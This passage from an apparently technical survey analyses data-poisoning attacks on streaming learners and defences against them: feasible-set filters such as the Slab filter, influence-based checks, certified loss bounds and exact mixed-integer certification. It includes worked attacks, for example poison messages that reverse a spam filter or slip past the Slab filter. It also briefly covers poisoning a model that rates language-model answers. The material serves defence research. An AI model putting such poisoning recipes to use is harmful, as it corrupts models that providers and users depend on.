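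These experiments also do not test the predictions about where in a stream to place the poison. The trees have no step-size schedule, and the deep networks had a constant learning rate, with the poison placed after all the clean training. The networks had seen every clean image 40 times before the attack began, so the CIFAR-10 results describe attacks on a well-trained network that keeps learning. They may not hold for a network still learning its task from a single pass.

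## Filters and guarantees for streaming learners

A provider who cannot rely on accuracy to reveal an attack can instead restrict which examples reach the learner, or calculate a limit on the harm that accepted examples can do. Wang and colleagues analysed the first option in 2019, treating each filter as a feasible set.

### Four feasible sets

All four filters reject examples whose feature vector is longer than a limit $R$. They differ in what else they require.

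- The norm limit requires nothing else.
- Under the labelling oracle, the attacker supplies only the features, and a human or an automated method adds the label.
- The distance-to-centroid filter uses the average feature vector of each class, $c_+$ and $c_-$, computed from an initial data set. It accepts an example only if the features lie within a distance $\tau$ of the centroid for the example's label.
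- The Slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two centroids. Its score is $|(c_+-c_-)^\top(x-c_y)|$, which is the distance along that line multiplied by the distance between the centroids.

For the spam filter with weights (1, −1), suppose the average spam message has features (0.6, −0.6) and the average legitimate one (−0.6, 0.6). The mislabelled message from earlier, with features (1, −1) and the label "legitimate", lies 2.26 from the legitimate centroid. With a threshold of 0.8, the distance filter and the Slab filter both reject it, while a norm limit of $\sqrt2$ lets it through. A genuine spam message with features (0.9, 0.3) lies 0.95 from the spam centroid, so the distance filter discards it. Measured only along the line between the centroids, that distance is 0.42, so the Slab filter keeps it.

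### Where accepted examples can push the weights

Without a regulariser, the logistic update adds $\eta q_t z_t$ to the weights, where $z_t = y_t x_t$ and the fraction $q_t$ is always positive. After any stream,

$$w_T = w_0 + \eta\sum_t q_t z_t .$$

The weights can therefore move only in directions that are positive combinations of accepted points $z$. Let $u = w^*-w_0$ be the direction from the starting model to the attacker's target.

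If the filter accepts every sufficiently short point along $u$, the attack is easy because SimplisticAttack can approach the target in a straight line, as it does under a norm limit.

The attacker cannot reach the target if some convex set contains every accepted point but no point along $u$. Dividing the sum above by its total multiplier gives a weighted average of accepted points, which must lie in that set. The sum therefore never points along $u$, no matter how many poison points the attacker inserts or where. Clean examples cannot help the attacker, because they pass through the same filter. Wang and colleagues call this case the hard regime.

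In the regime between these, the filter accepts some points along $u$ but none close to the origin, and the outcome depends on the lengths it allows. Suppose a single weight starts at 0.5, the target is 1, the step size is 1 and the only acceptable poison is $x = 2.5$ with the label +1. One update takes the weight to 1.058, and further poison only raises it, so the attacker can never make it exactly 1. That one update is enough, however, for an attacker who would settle for a model within 6% of the target.

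| Filter | Easy for the attacker | Target out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Accepts all short points toward the target | A convex set holds all accepted points and misses the target direction |
| Distance to centroid | $\tau$ exceeds the distance from the origin to either centroid | Both centroids favour the clean model, and $\tau$ is at most their distance from the origin along $u$ |
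| Slab | The accepted band of either class includes the origin | Both bands lie wholly on their own class's side of the origin, and the target lies on the opposite side |

The oracle's strength depends on its decision boundary as well as the accuracy of its labels. If the oracle labels by the sign of $v^\top x$, every accepted point satisfies $v^\top z \ge 0$, and no attacker can reach a target for which $v^\top u$ is negative, such as the reversed model. But if a human labels a message as spam only when its advertising rating exceeds 0.3, every message with ratings near zero is legitimate, so the attacker can move the model slightly in any direction with correctly labelled messages. At a step size of 0.1, about 90 messages with features (0.2, −0.2), all correctly labelled "legitimate", reverse the spam filter. An intercept in the learner would absorb part of this change.

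### Why the Slab filter can keep more clean data

In the spam example, both centroids lie 0.85 from the origin, and that distance is the largest threshold at which either centroid-based filter is in the hard regime. At that threshold, the filters remove different amounts of honest mail.

Suppose the centroids are symmetric about the origin and the clean examples of each class are normally distributed along the line between them. The Slab filter stays in the hard regime as long as its threshold is at most half the distance between the centroids. Within that limit, it can keep 70% of the clean data if the centroids are 2.1 standard deviations apart, and 80% if they are 2.6 apart.

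The distance filter adds up the deviations across all features. With 100 independent features of equal spread, a typical clean example lies about 10 standard deviations from its own centroid. In the same data, the centroids lie only 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations from the origin, so a threshold loose enough to keep half the examples is far inside the easy regime. Real features are correlated, which narrows the gap between these distances.

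In the hard regime, however, every example the Slab filter accepts lies on its own class's side of the origin along $c_+-c_-$, so a classifier with weights $c_+-c_-$ would label every accepted example correctly. The provider could have built this classifier before the stream began, and the learner never trains on an example that contradicts it. If spammers change their style enough that new spam falls on the wrong side, the filter discards the messages the learner needs.

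The Slab filter also places no limit on movement at right angles to the line, apart from the norm limit. With the threshold at 0.8, it accepts a message with features (1, 0.93) labelled "spam", because the message is 0.799 from the spam centroid along the line. Four copies change the spam filter's score for a legitimate message with features (0.5, 0.7) from −0.2 to just above zero, so the spam filter starts to block it. The attacker causes this error even though the reversed model remains out of reach.

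Centring the data also matters, because without it correctly labelled mail can push the weights the wrong way. If the centroids were at (2, 2) for spam and (1, 1) for legitimate mail, correctly labelled legitimate mail would push the weights toward the reversed classifier. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the overall mean from each data set.

### The filter needs clean data to start from

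The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the centroids and thresholds but cannot alter the data from which the provider computed them. In the experiments, this initial data consisted of 100 breast cancer examples, 1,000 examples from each image dataset and 5,000 film reviews.

The filter's protection depends heavily on the assumption that the initial data are clean. If an attacker had supplied 10% of the "legitimate" mail in the initial set, all with features (1, −1), the legitimate centroid would move from (−0.6, 0.6) to (−0.44, 0.44), only 0.62 from the origin. A Slab threshold of 0.8 would then be in the easy regime, and about 150 short messages that the filter accepts could reverse the weights. In the first version of their paper, from May 2019, Wang and colleagues also introduced attacks on the initial data and described them as powerful.

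A provider could update the centroids during the stream to follow genuine changes, but an attacker can drag centroids that are updated with the data they accept, as Kloft and Laskov showed for centroid detectors. A fixed filter resists this but slowly goes out of date.

### Semi-online test: can the attacker reverse the model?

The 2019 experiments covered the norm limit, the distance filter and the Slab filter. Wang and colleagues left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions for the real tasks.

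| Data set | Features | Clean stream, semi-online | Poison points appended | Stream, fully-online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bag against sandal | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the semi-online test described earlier, in which the attacker tried to reverse the clean model and the cosine with the reversed model measured its success. They used thresholds that kept from 10% to 100% of the clean examples, and predicted the boundaries of the regimes from the initial data alone.

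The Slab filter had the widest hard regime, staying in it even at thresholds that kept 70 to 80% of the clean examples. No attack worked in the hard regime, and the final model's test error stayed low. One of the attacks, adapted from the 2018 gradient-ascent method, tried to raise the model's validation loss directly and did not have to push it toward the reversed model. Its failure is some evidence that sideways pushes do less damage on real data than the two-feature example suggests.

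The attacks did not always begin to succeed at the predicted boundary of the easy regime. Just inside it, they often fell short of the target and the test error was only moderate. The attackers ran out of poison points, as they did under a tight norm limit, and a step size of 1 again let them come close to the target. The attacks still failed in the hard regime, which holds for any step size and budget.

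### Fully-online test: how many clean examples does the learner misclassify?

In the fully-online test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and saw only the current weights. The learner predicted each example before training on it. Wang and colleagues counted its errors on clean examples, including those the filter then discarded. They tried filter thresholds that kept 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the clean data.

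The Slab filter was the most effective on all four data sets, and the norm limit was the least effective. The distance filter beat the norm limit on Breast Cancer and the two image sets but not on the film reviews. This fits the dimension argument if the two kinds of review overlap heavily in their 100 features.

Results were worst on the IMDB film reviews and best on the cancer data. With weak filters, the learner made over 100 errors on about 900 clean reviews, more than the number of poison points. Some of these errors would occur without an attack, since film reviews are harder to classify than the other data.

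Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data usually gave the lowest error. Looser filters let the poison through, while stricter ones left the learner with too few examples. At the extreme, a norm limit below 1 in the one-weight task discussed earlier would discard every clean example and leave only poison. In practice, the provider's best threshold is therefore close to the edge of the Slab filter's hard regime, and sometimes beyond it.

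When the attacker supplied 20% of the stream, the error was high under the norm limit and still low under the Slab filter. Under the distance filter, the error rate typically stayed below the poisoned share of the stream. Wang and colleagues plot the error rates as curves and discuss them as rankings. They test only linear learners and list neural networks, hidden triggers and attacks on single inputs as future work. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the accumulating poison in deep networks that Pang and colleagues demonstrated two years later.

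### Judging an example by its effect

An example's position alone does not show how it will affect the current model, so *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2022) extends the Slab filter. The learner first removes examples with the filter, then estimates the influence of each remaining one, which is how much training on it would change the model's loss. It alters examples with above-average influence to reduce that influence before training on them. The method covers semi-online and fully-online attackers and needs pre-training data before the stream begins.

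A single update on the two-feature filter shows why influence can separate poison from clean data. With a step size of 0.1, training on the genuine spam message with features (0.8, −0.5) lowers the loss on that message by about 0.004. Training instead on (1, −1) labelled "legitimate" raises the loss on the genuine message by about 0.025, six times as much. If the learner halves the features of the mislabelled message, the increase falls to about 0.010, so the attacker needs more than twice as many points to do the same harm.

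Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Pre-training helps meet this assumption, but only at first. Clean but unusual examples also have high influence because the model gets them wrong, so a learner that reduces the effect of every influential example would probably adapt more slowly when the data change.

Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, propose a similar check on how each point affects the classifier, along with a defence that combines classifiers with different step sizes. With a curvature of 1, the last 40 examples carry 18% of the weight in a model trained with a step size of 0.005 and 87% in one trained with 0.05, so a burst of poison should make the two models disagree. A genuine change in the data would also make them disagree, so the rule for combining the models must favour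 the right one in each case.

### A bound on any adaptive attacker

Filters like these have hard regimes only for certain targets. Bose and colleagues (2025) instead bound the long-run average loss that any attacker can cause, including one who adapts each poison point to the learner's current state.

Each arriving example comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$, and the attacker must choose it from the fixed set of examples that the filter permits. The next weights $w'$ depend only on the current weights $w$, the attacker's choice $z$ and chance, so the sequence of weights is a Markov process.

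The bound uses an auxiliary function $h(w)$, which assigns a number to every possible model. The provider may choose any bounded function and then computes

$$B = \max_{w,\,z}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[h(w')] + \text{loss}(w) - h(w)\Big),$$

the largest value over all models and all permitted poison points. The argument takes three steps:

1. By the definition of $B$, the loss at time $t$ is at most $B + h(w_t) - \mathbb{E}[h(w_{t+1})]$, whatever the attacker does.
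2. Adding this inequality over $T$ updates cancels every intermediate value of $h$ on average. Only the first and last remain.
3. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average loss is at most $B$ plus a term that shrinks to zero as the stream grows.

Bose and colleagues obtain the same result from the duality theory of linear programming. A model's loss can exceed $B$ only if the next update is expected to lower the function $h$, so the attacker cannot keep the loss high forever. Every choice of $h$ gives a valid bound, but some choices give lower bounds than others.

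### The bound for a running estimate

Their simplest example is a learner that estimates an average with $w' = (1-\eta)w + \eta z$. If we measure values from the true mean, the correct estimate is 0. When the attacker always submits the value $r$, the average arriving value is $\epsilon r$, and so is the long-run average estimate, regardless of the step size $\eta$.

The step size affects only how much the estimate fluctuates. If the clean data have variance $s^2$, the long-run expected squared error under this fixed attack is

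$$\epsilon^2r^2 + \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,(1-\epsilon)(\epsilon r^2+s^2).$$

To bound every attack that stays within $r$ of the mean, take $h(w) = aw^2$. Working out the maximum over $w$ and $z$ gives

$$B(a) = \frac{\big(a\eta(1-\eta)\epsilon r\big)^2}{a\eta(2-\eta)-1} + a\eta^2\big(\epsilon r^2+(1-\epsilon)s^2\big),$$

provided that $a\eta(2-\eta)$ exceeds 1. The provider picks the $a$ that makes this smallest. For tiny steps the best $a$ is close to $1/\eta$, and the bound approaches $\epsilon^2r^2$, exactly what the fixed attack achieves. The table shows the squared error for a clean variance of 1, with 5% of the arrivals poisoned and poison at most 10 from the mean.

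| Step size | No attack | Fixed poison at 10 | Bound on any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.253 | 0.256 |

Smaller steps remove fluctuation but cannot bring the error below 0.25. Averaging the models would not lower this limit either, since every model has the same average shift. To lower it, the provider has to reduce the attacker's share of the stream or tighten the filter. Halving either $\epsilon$ or $r$ cuts the limit to a quarter of its value.

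### Does added noise help?

In the paper's mean-estimation experiment, the defence adds random noise to each update. Bose and colleagues set the shape of the noise using ten randomly drawn 20-dimensional Gaussian distributions, tested the defence on 50 others, and report that it significantly outperforms training without a defence.

The published formulas do not support this. Zero-mean noise leaves the shift $\epsilon r$ unchanged and increases the fluctuation. It enters the bound only through a term that is nonnegative whenever the bound is finite, so by these formulas, adding no noise is best. The advantage in the experiment probably comes from something the formulas leave out, such as how well the simulated attacker coped with noise.

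The paper also understates how much the added noise increases error on clean data. It gives the added squared error as $\eta^2$ times the total variance of the noise, which counts the noise from one update and omits what remains from earlier updates. The full factor is $\eta/(2-\eta)$, about 50 times larger at a step size of 0.01. The formula also omits the sampling noise of the clean data. Neither omission affects the general bound.

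### Certificates for linear classifiers

For classification, Bose and colleagues study a linear learner with the hinge loss and a regulariser of strength $\lambda$, with every example of length at most 1. Regularisation keeps the weights within distance $1/\lambda$ of the origin, so the average loss cannot exceed $1+1/\lambda$. This limit is too loose to be useful, since it is about 18 at the strongest regularisation they tried (0.06) and over 300 at the weakest (0.003).

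They again use a quadratic $h$ to get a tighter bound. This is difficult because the hinge loss updates the weights on some clean examples and not others, depending on the current weights. They replace each of these yes-or-no choices with a number between 0 and 1, which turns the maximisation into a problem that standard convex solvers can handle. The relaxation can only raise the bound, so the certificate stays valid.

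The certificate also helps the provider choose the step size and regularisation. The provider minimises the clean loss plus a constant times the certificate. It does not know the stream's distribution in advance, so it averages this objective over related tasks. For the MNIST task of telling 1s from 7s, for example, Bose and colleagues used four other pairs of digits, such as 4 against 9. Stronger regularisation lowers the bound on the damage an attacker can do, but it can hurt the clean model. If the clean data have a margin $\rho$, a classifier needs weights of length at least $1/\rho$ to have zero hinge loss on them, and its weights cannot be that long when $\lambda$ is larger than $\rho$. The paper measures this trade-off in loss and does not report how much clean accuracy is lost.

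They tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1 to 5% of the examples poisoned. A pretrained network turned each image into features, and they kept the 30 directions with the most variance. Against three attacks (one large gradient step, several small ones, and label flips), the measured loss was always below the certificate, as expected for a valid bound. The remaining gap could come from weak attacks or a loose certificate.

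A further test used HelpSteer, a data set of ratings for language-model answers, to train a model that predicts how helpful or correct an answer is. Poor choices of step size and regularisation left the model vulnerable to the attacks, and the certificate was high for the same choices. The model was again linear, with 30 features from a pretrained language model. This is far from the foundation models that motivate the paper, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

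### What the certificate assumes about time

The attacker in this framework controls what the poison contains but not when it arrives, and timing matters a good deal in a stream. Suppose the running estimate uses a step size of 0.005 on a stream of 40,000 examples, 40 of them poisoned. If the poison arrives at random, it shifts the average estimate by 0.1% of the distance between the poison and the true mean. If all 40 points arrive at the end, they make up 18% of the final model, as calculated earlier. The certificate covers a small group of malicious users who are active at random times, but not users who coordinate a burst.

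The framework also requires the same update rule at every step, so it applies directly to a constant step size but not to a decaying one. The bound concerns a long-run average, so the starting model can still matter in a short stream. Regularisation alone takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates to erase the starting weights, which ranges from about 3,300 to nearly seven million across the settings Bose and colleagues searched.

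### Exact answers for very small problems

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the randomness and computes the worst case for one data set, starting model and order of examples. The attacker is clairvoyant, as in the 2018 work, and may alter up to $n$ examples at any positions.

The method writes the whole training run as one optimisation problem. A binary variable for each example records whether the attacker altered it, and other variables hold the altered features and label. Constraints reproduce every gradient and weight update, and the objective counts the final model's errors on test data. Each attack the solver finds is feasible, so it sets a lower limit on the worst case, while relaxed versions of the problem give an upper limit. When the two limits are equal, the solver has proved that no other attack does more damage than the best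 one it found.

The formulation allows training in small batches over several passes, so in principle it covers online gradient descent, which makes a single pass with one example per batch. The published experiments did not test that case. On the Iris flower data, for example, the learner made four passes over 80 examples in batches of 20, for a total of only 16 updates.

The experiments were also small in other ways. The three data sets had between 80 and 320 training examples and at most ten features, every model was a single linear layer, and each run was limited to one hour.

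On a synthetic data set of 100 points in two interleaved half-moons, flipping a few labels changed the decision boundary significantly. The solver proved the optimal attack only for five or fewer flips. For six or more, it ran out of time and returned a bound that is valid but may be loose. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Every update also multiplies unknown weights by unknown data, which weakens the solver's relaxations.

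Earlier certification methods, which bound each training step separately, could guarantee only 0% accuracy on these problems. The exact method is an advance for tiny models, and researchers could use it to measure how close heuristic attacks on short streams come to the best possible attack. So far it has solved only problems much smaller than a stream of 400 examples with 40 altered.

An attacker can also aim to maximise the total training loss over all updates. In a test on data from 320 diabetes patients, the attacker could change 50 of the target values by up to 0.5 each, and the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. This objective resembles the 2019 fully-online one but also counts the loss on the altered examples, so some of the measured damage is the learner's failure to fit false data.
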